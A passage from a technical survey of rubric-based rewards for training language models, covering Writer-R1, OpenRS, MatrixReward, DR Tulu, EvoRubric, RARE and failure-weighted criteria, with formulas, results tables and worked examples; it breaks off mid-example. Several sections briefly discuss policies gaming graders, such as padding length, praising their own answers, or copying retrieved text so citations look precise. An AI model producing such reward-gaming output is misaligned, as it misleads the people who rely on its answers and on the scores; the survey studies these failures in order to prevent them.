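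They also used their grader to select training examples, but selection added little to the gain from training. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 24,000 examples raised its WritingBench score from 7.43 to 8.46 out of 10. Training on only the half that the grader rated higher raised it to 8.49.

### How Writer-R1 builds a rubric

Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, use prompt-specific criteria to train a writing model. They have Qwen3-32B build each rubric in three steps:

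1. It proposes 15 to 20 qualities to assess, with a reason for each. At least half must be specific to the prompt.
2. It merges overlapping proposals and drops marginal ones, leaving 5 to 8 criteria.
3. In a separate request for each criterion, it describes 5 to 8 levels of performance. Each level covers two scores, such as 1–2 or 3–4.

The maximum score for a criterion therefore depends on how many levels the model wrote, usually between 10 for five levels and 16 for eight. The reward divides the total score by the total of the maxima:

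$$r = \frac{\sum_k s_k}{\sum_k s_k^{\max}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the response's score on criterion $k$. This formula gives more weight to criteria with more levels. Suppose imagery has a maximum of 16 and clarity a maximum of 10. A poem with half marks for imagery and full marks for clarity gets 18/26, or 0.69, while one with the reverse gets 21/26, or 0.81. With equal weights both would get 0.75. The instructions are to use levels that a grader can tell apart, with no mention of importance, so these weights are partly accidental.

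If the grader fails to return any valid score, the response gets a reward of 0.4, which can distort training. If seven responses in a group of eight earn 0.80 and the grader fails on the last, that response gets an advantage of −2.65, and the update makes it much less likely even if it was the best of the eight. In a group of weak responses, a reward of 0.4 could instead make the ungraded response more likely. Shen, Liu and colleagues handle this more safely by giving the whole group the same reward after three failed attempts, so the policy learns nothing from the failure.

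### Training a policy that can see its rubric

Unusually, Zhao and colleagues append the rubric to the user's request, so the policy has the criteria in its prompt when it writes. For new requests, a separate 4-billion-parameter model writes the rubric, so the user doesn't have to supply one.

Qwen3-32B rewrote and expanded 6,000 writing prompts into a training set of about 19,000. It then wrote five responses to each of 15,000 prompts, and the policy learned to imitate the response with the highest rubric score. The remaining 4,000 or so prompts were used for reinforcement learning with GSPO, with eight responses per prompt. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits changes in the probability of a whole response rather than of each token.

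Zhao and colleagues compared their three-step rubrics with rubrics that Qwen3-32B wrote in a single request. The scores below are for Qwen3-4B on WritingBench, rescaled to a maximum of 1:

| Training | All prompts | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Imitation without rubrics | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| Imitation, single-request rubrics | 0.719 | 0.65 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 | 0.78 |
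| Imitation, three-step rubrics | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 | 0.84 |

The three-step rubrics led to scores 0.097 higher both before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added only 0.047 overall with either kind of rubric, though it added more on literature and art. About three-quarters of the total gain was already present after imitation.

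Part of that gain may come from having a rubric while writing, which the untrained model in the first row lacked. Another experiment in the paper supports this explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.796 when it answered directly and 0.864 when it could revise its drafts up to four times using feedback based on the small model's rubrics. The higher score is slightly above that of the trained 4-billion-parameter policy, and it required no additional training of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. None of the runs in the table used a rubric as the reward without also giving it to the policy, so the results can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the instructions.

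### Other judges and human experts

Qwen3-8B, trained in the same way, rose from 0.713 to 0.871. Gains were smaller on HelloBench, a test of long-form text, where Qwen3-8B rose from 0.682 to 0.733. The smaller model's HelloBench score rose overall but fell on summarization, from 0.736 to 0.685.

WritingBench's criteria also come from a language model, so a policy that has learned to satisfy one model's criteria may score well on another's without pleasing readers as much. Some of the advantage disappears with other judges. On literature and art, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored 0.84 with WritingBench's own grader, against 0.79 for the 32-billion-parameter model from *LongWriter-Zero* (2025). It scored lower than that model with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (0.65 to 0.68) and GLM-5.1 (0.48 to 0.53), and about the same with Kimi K2. The 8-billion-parameter policy scored higher than the *LongWriter-Zero*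 model with all four judges.

Four experts also graded the responses without knowing which model had written them. The average score they gave rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller policy and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger one. This is good evidence that the policies satisfy the benchmark's criteria better and don't merely exploit a grader's mistakes. But the experts had to use those same criteria, so their scores don't show whether they would have preferred the trained models' stories.

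### Criteria for each pair of responses

A score from 1 to 10 has no fixed meaning for a poem, and scores may become harder to separate as the policy improves. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoRS* that with a fixed scoring system, the scores of later responses fell within a narrower range. Comparing two responses avoids the need for an absolute scale, but a response's result then depends on which response it is compared with.

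Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, write new criteria for each comparison. Their system, OpenRS, starts from a general guide that they call a meta-rubric. It covers how to write criteria, what to prioritize and which faults are unacceptable. For each pair of responses, a language model lists the important differences, writes weighted criteria based on them, and gives a verdict on each criterion from −2 (the first response is much worse) to +2 (much better). The score is the weighted average of the verdicts:

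$$s_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose two butterfly poems are compared on imagery (weight 3), clarity (weight 2) and rhythm (weight 1). If the first is much better in imagery, slightly worse in clarity and equal in rhythm, its score is (6 − 2 + 0)/6, or 0.67.

Comparing every pair in a group of eight would take 28 comparisons. OpenRS picks one response at random and compares the other seven with it. Code or another fixed check handles requirements such as a word limit:

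$$R_i = s_{i,\text{ref}} + \gamma \sum_c \phi_c$$

Here $s_{i,\text{ref}}$ is the score against the randomly chosen response, $\phi_c$ is +1 if the response meets requirement $c$ and −1 if it doesn't, and $\gamma$ sets how much these requirements count.

One poem may beat the reference for its imagery and another for its restraint, which suits a task where answers can be good in different ways. But the training algorithm treats the two scores as if they were on the same scale, even though they come from different criteria.

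Jia and colleagues tested the parts of the system by measuring how often the system agreed with preference labels. RewardBench v2 covers chat, reasoning and safety, and the Chinese part of PPE Preference covers more than 40 kinds of user request.

| Version | RewardBench v2 | PPE, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Complete OpenRS | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| Without listing the differences first | 88.9% | 80.6% |
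| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2% | 75.5% |
| Scoring each response separately | 86.1% | 76.2% |
| Initial guide, before refinement | 85.4% | 74.6% |

The wording of the guide mattered as much as comparing responses. Experts wrote the first version, and an automated search then edited it, keeping the edits that best matched about 2,000 human preference labels. People also helped adapt the guide to particular domains, which accounts for 1.4 points of the PPE result, where tastes vary most.

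The benefit was less clear when Jia and colleagues used OpenRS as a training reward. The average over five benchmarks was 68.4 with an ordinary reward model, 69.4 when OpenRS scored responses separately and 71.3 when it compared them. Almost three-quarters of the gain over the reward model came from Judgemark, which tests judging rather than writing. The EQ-Bench score for emotional intelligence fell from 82.2 to 81.2.

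### Fixed criteria, compared across the whole group

MatrixReward uses the same criteria for every response in a group. DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes three to five criteria, worth 1 to 3 points each, based on the prompt and four existing answers ranked by quality. It is instructed to use the ranking only as guidance and to write criteria that could also suit other good answers.

The policy then writes eight responses, and a judge compares all 28 pairs on each criterion. A win counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. The *win rate* of response $i$ on criterion $k$ is its average result against the other seven:

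$$M_{ik} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \ne i} z_{ijk}$$

Shen, Liu and colleagues combine the points from the rubric with a second set of weights, which they calculate from the win rates:

$$a_k \propto \sigma_k \sum_{\ell \ne k} (1 - \rho_{k\ell})$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the rescaled win rates on criterion $k$, and $\rho_{k\ell}$ is their correlation with those on criterion $\ell$. A criterion gets more weight if it separates the responses and doesn't repeat what other criteria measure.

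The reward is based on distance instead of a weighted sum. The best weighted result on each criterion, taken from any of the eight responses, forms an ideal profile, and the worst results form its opposite. If $D_i^+$ is a response's distance from the ideal and $D_i^-$ its distance from the opposite, then

$$r_i = \frac{D_i^-}{D_i^+ + D_i^-}$$

For the butterfly prompt, the best of eight poems has distances of 0.013 and 0.232, which give it a reward of 0.95. The worst gets 0.07. The calculated weights hardly matter here because they change the shares of the four criteria by only about one percentage point.

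The example also casts doubt on whether the judge assesses each criterion separately. One criterion is mainly whether the response is an original poem. All eight responses were poems, so most comparisons on this criterion should have been ties, with win rates near 0.5, but the win rates ranged from 0.29 to 0.89. The published figures imply an average correlation of about 0.76 between criteria. The judge may have applied one overall preference to every criterion, although a better poem could also be better on several criteria.

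### What comparison adds

Shen, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 general chat prompts with several kinds of reward:

| Verdicts used in training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison on each criterion | 85.4 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 63.7 |
| The same, all criteria in one request | 83.5 | 40.9 | 61.1 | 63.5 |
| One overall comparison | 83.6 | 40.0 | 60.6 | 63.0 |
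| Absolute score on each criterion | 72.3 | 36.9 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| One overall absolute score | 63.9 | 33.1 | 60.2 | 62.0 |

The first and fourth rows use the same formulas for weights and rewards, so they give the fairest test of comparative scoring against absolute scoring. Comparative scoring gained 13 points on AlpacaEval 2, which also scores by comparison, but less than 2 on WritingBench, which uses absolute scores. The same Qwen model judged both the training responses and the benchmark answers, so the policies trained on its comparisons may have learned the kinds of responses that model tends to pick in a comparison, which would help most on AlpacaEval 2.

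Separate criteria added less than the switch to comparison. A single overall comparison averaged 61.8 over the four benchmarks, against 63.0 for the complete method. The separate criteria helped only when combined with the distance formula. With an ordinary weighted average of the win rates instead, the average fell to 59.8, below the single overall comparison.

Comparing responses on each criterion separately also takes a lot of compute. A four-criterion rubric needs 112 requests per group, and the full training run used 2 billion judge tokens. Asking about all the criteria in one request reduced the total to 0.52 billion tokens and lowered the average score by only 0.8 points. Absolute scoring used 0.07 billion tokens.

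### Variety and human readers

None of these three rewards gives a response credit for differing from the others in its group. If the grader consistently prefers one kind of opening or ending, training will make that kind more common, even if every criterion allows alternatives. In the butterfly example, the best and worst poems start with the same line, and both then deny any "flutter" or "flight". This shows how little variety a group can contain for training to select from. It doesn't show that training made the poems alike, because the prompt practically dictates the first line.

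Rubrics can change a model's style, as Huang and colleagues showed when they tried to make a model sound more human. Jia and colleagues report that their policy expressed opinions more richly and took clearer positions than one trained with an ordinary reward model, a move away from the neutral tone of a typical assistant. However, a policy can become more expressive and still write every story in the same new voice.

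The benchmark results don't show whether training makes the writing more alike. Zhao and colleagues generated one response per prompt, and the grader scored each without seeing the others, so a policy that gave every story the same structure and ending could still do well. The narrowing scores in *EvoRS* are also inconclusive, because the texts may have grown more alike or different texts may all have become good enough to get similar marks. A direct test would collect many stories for the same prompt before and after training and measure how much they differ. Neither *Writer-R1* nor *MatrixReward* reports such a test.

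There are few tests with human readers, and most check a grader rather than a trained policy. Shen and colleagues used no human readers, and *WritingBench* used annotators to validate its scoring. *LongWriter-Zero* comes closer to ordinary reading by comparing its model with six leading ones on 200 real user instructions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and human evaluations as a check.

Even the human scores for *Writer-R1* hide differences in taste, because they are averages over four experts. A story that two experts love and two dislike can get the same score as one that all four find merely competent, so training a policy on such averages would not favor the first story over the second.

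## Rubrics revised during training, from October 2025

A rubric written before training lists the strengths and faults its writer expected, but the policy changes during training and can develop faults nobody foresaw. Huang and colleagues, for example, wrote their rule against self-praise only after their policy started praising its own answers.

Criteria also stop being useful when they become *saturated*, meaning that nearly every response meets them. In the chest-pain example, once every response tells the son to call an ambulance, criterion A adds the same 5 points to each and no longer affects the advantages. From October 2025, several groups had a language model revise the criteria during training, whereas other methods keep the text and change only the weights.

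### Online Rubrics Elicitation

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start with a human-written rubric for each prompt and add criteria at every training step:

1. The current policy writes eight responses, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the responses in pairs, one from each model. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria with positive weights.
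3. A language model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the current policy's responses on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO uses the resulting rewards.

The next time the algorithm reaches the same prompt, it starts again from the human-written rubric. Every new criterion must come from something in one of the responses, and o3-mini is instructed not to add criteria from its own knowledge.

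One prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and its rubric gives 9 points for stating that limewater turns milky. Two responses include this and get the same score. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which Rezaei and colleagues consider a strength the rubric doesn't reward. The other adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about solubility. Comparing the two responses can produce one criterion for mentioning that the reaction is specific and another for staying on topic.

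The paper also gives a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, and the rubric lacks a set $I$ of them. If $g_U$ is the policy update under the true reward and $g_R$ the update under the rubric, then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\sum_{i \in I} |w_i|$$

The square root depends on the policy, and the sum is the total weight of the missing criteria. If those criteria are worth 5 points in total and o3-mini finds one worth 3, the limit on the error falls by 60%. This assumes that the new criterion belongs on the true list. A mistaken criterion would add its own error, which the formula leaves out.

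### What the new criteria added

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and, in a separate experiment, on 1,864 expert prompts in science and mathematics. The first two columns below show scores on held-out prompts under human-written rubrics that exclude the added criteria.

| Rubric used in training | General | Expert | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
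|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, fixed | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| With universal criteria | 59.4 | 39.7 | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| With criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| With pairs, starting model as control | 62.7 | 41.4 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| With pairs, previous policy as control | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

The universal criteria are those Viswanathan and colleagues attached to every checklist. Adding criteria from pairs raised the human-rubric scores by about 2 points. It raised AlpacaEval scores by up to 8.6 points, but correcting for answer length cut that gain to between 2.4 and 3.5, so longer answers probably account for much of it.

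Criteria from single responses did nearly as well on the human-written rubrics, so much of that gain may come from having more criteria of any kind. Those single responses came from the fixed starting model, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of using pairs from the benefit of following the current policy. A run with criteria from pairs of the starting model's responses, fixed before training, would have helped to separate them.

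Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the method with their own in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*. On three models, the method averaged 0.1, 1.4 and 1.3 points higher across seven benchmarks than training with fixed rubrics. These gains are in the same direction as the original results, but smaller than those results might suggest.

### DR Tulu

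Deep research agents search for sources and write long answers with citations. A model that writes a rubric from memory may lack the relevant facts, and the agent may find evidence that the rubric doesn't account for. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) therefore runs a web search for each question and has GPT-4.1 write the first criteria from the results. These criteria stay in use throughout training.

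At each step, GPT-4.1 also reads the policy's responses, the material retrieved for each one and the existing criteria. It then writes new positive criteria, which reward strengths or newly found information, and new negative criteria, which describe bad behaviors such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look more precise.

Without a limit, the list of criteria would grow at every step. After grading the responses, the system therefore drops each evolving criterion on which all responses scored the same. It then keeps a fixed number of the rest, choosing those whose scores have the highest standard deviation. Unlike Online Rubrics Elicitation, it can reuse a new criterion it has kept when the same question comes up later.

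DR Tulu started as Qwen3-8B, which was first trained to imitate 16,000 examples from GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then raised its average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. OpenAI's deep research system averaged 64.9. On one of the benchmarks, it cost about \$1.80 per question, compared with \$0.0018 for DR Tulu. The best earlier open system averaged 50.0, partly because it gave no citations, which one of the benchmarks grades.

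Revision accounts for only a small part of the improvement. When Shao and colleagues trained with only the initial search-based criteria, the average score over three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, though the gap grew as training went on. Searching for facts before writing the rubric also helped without later revision. In a separate 500-step experiment with fixed rubrics, the average rose from 54.7 before training to 56.7 with search-based criteria and 55.6 with criteria written without a search.

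### EvoRubric: one model for answers and criteria

In both of these systems, a separate commercial model writes the criteria. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the policy write them and trains it to write better ones. For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers. It then proposes four sets of new criteria, given those answers, a fixed base rubric and any criteria saved from earlier visits to that prompt.

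A frozen copy of the starting model checks every proposal. For medical prompts, it rejects a criterion that:

- conflicts with medical facts;
- can't be verified;
- repeats the base rubric;
- gives generic advice;
- rewards length for its own sake;
- demands an irrelevant format.

A separate grader, GPT-OSS-120B, applies the surviving criteria to the eight answers. The policy's reward for a set of criteria is then

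$$R_{\text{criteria}} = v + v d + v \max(0, \rho) - \text{penalties}$$

Here $v$ is the share of proposals that pass the check, $d$ is the share of passing criteria that separate the answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the set's scores for the eight answers and the average scores from the other sets.

If six of eight proposed criteria pass, three of those six separate the answers, and the correlation is 0.6, the reward before penalties is 0.75 + 0.375 + 0.45, or 1.575. The penalties discourage degenerate rubrics and apply to sets with more than 10 criteria, outputs longer than 4,096 tokens, and sets in which more than 60% of the criteria have the same absolute weight. If seven of the eight criteria had the same absolute weight, the set would lose about 0.34.

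Each prompt has a saved list of up to ten criteria, and only the set that agrees best with the others can add to it. The system removes saved criteria once they saturate, then the oldest ones if the list is still too long. An answer's reward is its score on the base rubric plus its score on the saved and new criteria, minus a penalty for excessive length. Both scores range from −1 to 1.

| Rubric used in training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
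|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.3 | 54.5 |
| Fixed | 52.9 | 59.1 |
| Revised by an untrained model of the same size | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| EvoRubric | 56.3 | 61.1 |

These are averages over five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science, with three runs per method. When an untrained model revised the rubric, scores were almost the same as with a fixed rubric. EvoRubric's gain therefore depends on training the rubric writer or on other parts of the system.

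Guan and colleagues removed those parts one at a time in medical training of the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 45.1 | 53.8 |
| Without training the policy to write criteria | 41.6 | 49.9 |
| Without the reward for separating answers | 38.9 | 51.1 |
| Without the reward for agreement | 40.8 | 50.2 |
| Without saved criteria | 42.3 | 52.4 |
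| Without the validity check | 43.1 | 47.8 |
| Fixed rubric | 38.9 | 53.0 |

Every reduced version did worse than the fixed rubric on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical test. Training without the validity check left the policy below its starting score of 49.3. On HealthBench, which supplied the training prompts, most reduced versions still beat the fixed rubric. Revising rubrics without all the supporting parts may therefore improve results on prompts like those in training but worsen them elsewhere.

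Human annotators compared answers from EvoRubric's policy with those from a policy trained on criteria from GPT-4.1. Across 50 medical prompts, they preferred EvoRubric's answers overall for 48% and the other policy's for 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. EvoRubric's answers were more often the more concise of the two but less often the more complete.

Training one model as both policy and rubric writer also doesn't ensure that its rubrics keep distinguishing between responses. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B in both roles, alternating between them in phases of fixed length. The share of 100 test prompts for which every response earned the same reward fell from 32% at step 200 to 27% by step 400, then rose to 44% at step 1,000.

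### RARE: replacing only what has saturated

DR Tulu keeps a fixed-size list of criteria, so it can drop one that still separates responses if others separate them more. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allows a criterion to change only when all eight responses earn full marks on it. It keeps a criterion that every response fails, because that criterion may describe something the policy still has to learn.

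When at least one criterion qualifies, GPT-5.4 compares the eight responses and writes up to three replacements based on differences that the remaining criteria don't cover. Each replacement has the same maximum score as the criterion it replaces, so the total available points don't change. The grader then scores the same responses on the replacements, and GRPO combines these scores with the existing scores on the remaining criteria. The revised rubric stays in place the next time training returns to the prompt.

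The main experiments train Qwen3-4B to write video scripts. For one ghost story, all eight scripts earned full marks on a criterion for including the requested elements. The criterion that replaced it was whether the ending explains the earlier events. One script kept full marks because its reveal accounts for the clues. Another got zero because it called the ghost a fear of failure but didn't explain the supernatural events.

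Tian and colleagues tried replacements that describe a desired quality and replacements that describe a flaw seen in the scripts, with full marks for avoiding it. GPT-5.4 scored the results on 12 fixed measures, with 596 test requests and four runs per method:

| Rubric used in training | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.7 |
| Fixed, one per request | 72.0 |
| DR Tulu's revision method, adapted to scripts | 70.4 |
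| RARE, desired qualities | 74.0 |
| RARE, both kinds | 74.6 |
| RARE, flaws | 75.8 |

Criteria about mistakes had not helped in studies by Gunjal and colleagues or by Li, Zhao and colleagues, but the rubric writers in those studies had to predict the mistakes before training, whereas GPT-5.4 could identify the ones the current policy was making.

The adapted version of DR Tulu's method did worse than a fixed rubric, so revising rubrics can do harm. DR Tulu's searches supplied new facts, a source that script writing lacks. Unlike RARE, the adapted method also adds criteria and points from one visit to the next.

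GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacements and judged the results, but Claude Sonnet 5 also preferred the RARE scripts to those from fixed rubrics. So did computer science doctoral students, who favored RARE in 38 of 60 comparisons and the fixed rubric in 13, with no decision in the other nine. The gains were smaller in single runs on other tasks: 8.34 out of 10 against 8.26 on WritingBench, and 4.26 out of 5 against 4.15 on BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities. In script training, the revisions increased the number of model requests by 7.8%.

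The best-controlled test of revision uses a related version, in which all requests for one type of video share a rubric. Tian and colleagues continued training from the first revision twice, once with the old rubric and once with the new, and kept everything else the same, including the order of the data. After 20 steps, the run with the new rubric scored an average of 0.79 points higher across the three video types, which is a modest effect but comes from a single revision.

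### Whether criteria drift with the policy

Criteria based on the policy's own responses may end up rewarding what the policy already does. GRPO prevents the simplest form of this, because a criterion that every response meets doesn't affect the advantages. A habit found in only some responses is more dangerous, because a criterion that rewards it can reinforce it.

Suppose four of eight responses end with an unnecessary table, and one of the eight corrects a false assumption in the question. If each response scores 0 or 1, a criterion that rewards the table has a standard deviation of 0.50, and one that rewards the correction has a standard deviation of 0.33. If the rubric writer proposed both, DR Tulu's rule would rank the table criterion higher. Training would then make the table more common until the criterion saturated and dropped out, and the model would still add unnecessary tables.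 Zhang, Xu and colleagues warn that length and formatting can make new criteria look informative in this way.

A fault that all the responses share is harder to find because comparing them doesn't reveal it. Even if GPT-4.1 writes a criterion against the fault, DR Tulu drops that criterion because every response scores the same. Comparing the current policy with the starting model could reveal a fault acquired during training, but in Online Rubrics Elicitation this did about as well on the benchmarks as comparing it with the previous policy.

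The new criteria can also repeat the policy's mistakes. In the carbon dioxide example, the claim treated as a strength is false, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A criterion that rewarded this claim would teach the policy an error.

Guan and colleagues measured this kind of decay directly. Three annotators with experience of medical rubrics examined the saved criteria for 20 prompts after each pass through the training data. These are the shares they judged invalid for the 8-billion-parameter model:

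| Passes completed | With validity check | Without validity check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 24.2% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 33.1% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 39.1% |

Without the check, factual errors were the most common fault at the end, and about 5% of the saved criteria rewarded length. The check greatly reduced the problem but didn't stop the increase. The rule for removing criteria may contribute, because it drops a sound criterion once the policy has learned to meet it but can keep a flawed one that still separates answers.

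Online Rubrics Elicitation, DR Tulu and EvoRubric all **keep the initial criteria**, which limits how far a policy can move from the original standard. Responses that start to neglect an initial requirement lose points. But while every response meets the initial criteria, only the added criteria determine which responses training reinforces, so the initial ones can't correct a bad addition.

RARE does not protect saturated criteria in this way. It replaced a criterion only after all eight scripts had earned full marks on it, and Tian and colleagues checked whether the policy still met the replaced criteria. Of the new scripts it wrote for the same requests, 86.6% earned full marks on all the replaced criteria halfway through training, and 90.4% did at the end. The policy mostly kept what it had learned, but without a comparison run, it is unclear whether keeping the old criteria would have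 prevented the lapses.

An outside model that knows more than the policy can reject criteria the policy would accept. EvoRubric's checker is outside the policy only in that training doesn't change it, and it starts with the same gaps in knowledge. Its decisions agreed with the annotators' in 78.5% of cases. When Guan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the criteria instead, the trained policy scored 42.3 on HealthBench, 2.9 points below EvoRubric, so a stronger writer didn't replace the rest of the system. DR Tulu also worked with Qwen3-8B as both rubric writer and grader, averaging 58.3 after 1,000 steps, against 59.6 with the OpenAI models.

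**Held-out validation** tests the trained policy against a standard that revision can't change. The gains of about 2 points on unseen human-written rubrics are good evidence that Online Rubrics Elicitation did more than teach the policy to satisfy the criteria it had added. RARE's fixed measures and human comparisons serve the same purpose. But these tests take place outside the revision loop. The update rules check whether a new criterion separates the current responses and, in EvoRubric, whether a model rates it as valid. They don't require the revised rubric to rank a separate set of human-judged responses correctly before it enters training. That requirement would catch a bad revision before the policy learned from it.

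## Weighting criteria by how often the model fails them, 2026

Rewriting a rubric during training can introduce false or trivial criteria. Other methods keep the wording and change only each criterion's weight.

A criterion may deserve more weight because it matters more to the user or because the policy fails it more often, and these reasons can conflict. In the chest-pain example, telling the son to call an ambulance matters most. But once nearly all responses do that, a developer might give more weight to the list of symptoms that most responses leave out. In 2026 researchers published methods based on each reason.

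### Comparing the importance of two criteria at a time

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, weight criteria by importance. In one of their examples of equal weighting, an answer that gets the capital of France wrong outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

Developers often have a language model write a weight for every criterion in one request. Yang and colleagues suspect that this demands too many judgments at once, so they ask a simpler question, which of two criteria matters more for the prompt:

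1. The model compares every pair of criteria twice, with the order swapped. One criterion counts as more important only if both answers agree.
2. The results go into a matrix $A$. Its entry $a_{ij}$ is a fixed number $\alpha$ (greater than 1) if criterion $i$ is more important than criterion $j$, $1/\alpha$ if it is less important, and 1 otherwise.
3. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ are the solution of $A\mathbf{w} = \lambda_{\max}\mathbf{w}$ that sums to 1, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. If the comparisons fit together perfectly, each ratio $w_i/w_j$ equals $a_{ij}$.
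4. If the comparisons conflict too much, the model repeats them with its earlier judgments and reasons in view. The new matrix replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

Take criteria A (call an ambulance), B (list the symptoms) and C (stay seated), and let $\alpha$ be 2. If the model judges A more important than B and C, and B more important than C, the matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

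and the weights are 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. This is very close to the 5, 3 and 2 points in the original rubric, although the model never had to choose a number.

The weights depend only on the prompt and the rubric, so they can be calculated once and used for all responses. However, the number of requests grows with the square of the number of criteria. Three criteria need 6 requests per round, and 30 criteria need 870.

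Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six sets of response pairs with known preferences. Every method used the same criteria and the same verdicts. These are the averages over the six sets:

| Weights | Better response scored higher |
|---|---|
| Equal | 73.0% |
| Numbers written in one request | 73.2% |
| Importance labels, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* | 74.5% |
| Lower weights for correlated criteria | 74.7% |
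| Pairwise comparisons of importance | 75.7% |

The correlation-based weights come from Shen and colleagues' method for avoiding double counting and involve no judgment of importance. They still recovered more than half of the gain over equal weights, so part of the problem with equal weights may be that criteria overlap. The last point of difference slightly overstates the advantage of pairwise comparison, because the researchers chose $\alpha$ and the consistency threshold separately for each test set. But every value of $\alpha$ they tried from 2 upward beat the correlation-based weights on average over four of the sets.

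The researchers then trained three small policies with GRPO on WildChat prompts. The scores are AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, corrected for length:

| Weights used in training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.7 | 30.1 | 42.1 |
| Equal | 19.1 | 33.8 | 43.7 |
| Lower for correlated criteria | 20.4 | 36.5 | 45.8 |
| Pairwise importance | 23.5 | 37.7 | 46.4 |

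On Arena-Hard, corrected for style, the gains over equal weights were smaller, between 1.0 and 2.9 points. Gunjal and colleagues had found that importance labels made no difference in medical training. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the prompts, rubrics and weighting methods all differed. Yang and colleagues warn that in a field such as medicine the model may not know enough to judge what matters. They did not compare their weights with weights based on failures.

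### Counting failures before or during training

The *failure frequency* of a criterion is the share of responses that don't meet it. A developer can measure it once before training, by having one or more models answer each prompt, and keep the resulting weights for the whole run. Alternatively, the training program can keep updating it from the policy's latest responses.

Counting failures before training can draw on many responses and gives the developer time to inspect any criterion that nearly every model fails. Because the weights stay fixed, a reward of 0.6 also means the same thing throughout training. But a count taken from several models measures how hard a criterion is for models in general, which may differ from what the policy being trained gets wrong. The count also goes out of date. A criterion that the policy learns early keeps its high weight, and one that every model passed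 at the start keeps a weight of zero even if the policy later fails it.

Counting failures during training corrects both problems and adds little computation, because the grader has to check the responses anyway. But a group of eight responses is a small sample, so the weight will fluctuate even when the policy isn't changing. If the policy meets a criterion half of the time, the pass rate in a group that size has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.

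### CompoWorld's rule

*CompoWorld* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule of the second kind for training agents on tasks that span several online services. In one task, the agent prepares a community meetup using a calendar, a mailbox, a forum and a weather service. The agent must tell confirmed volunteers that their pins are reserved, leave out those who already have theirs, and move the event online if snow is forecast. Programs check the criteria for these tasks, but the rule works with any yes-or-no verdicts, including those on open-ended text.

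An agent completes a task only if it meets every criterion, so it can have a high average score but complete few tasks. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the trained model earned 72.7% of the available partial credit on average but completed 32.3% of the tasks.

The rule gives each criterion a weight equal to its failure frequency plus a small constant:

$$w_j = \lambda + (1 - p_j), \qquad R_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j b_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

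Here $p_j$ is the share of the response group that meets criterion $j$, and $b_{ij}$ is 1 if response $i$ meets it and 0 otherwise. The constant $\lambda$, set to 0.01, keeps every weight above zero. The weights are the same for all eight responses in a group, and the program recalculates them for each new group.

Suppose a rubric has four equally important criteria, and 8, 6, 1 and 0 of the eight responses meet them:

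| Criterion | Responses that meet it | Failure frequency | Share under equal weights | Share under failure weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

The last column leaves out $\lambda$. Including it would change the shares by less than half a percentage point. Criterion 4 gets the largest share but can't affect training here, because no response met it and so they all score the same on it.

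To see the effect on individual responses, suppose that six of them meet criteria 1 and 2, one meets 1 and 3, and one meets only 1:

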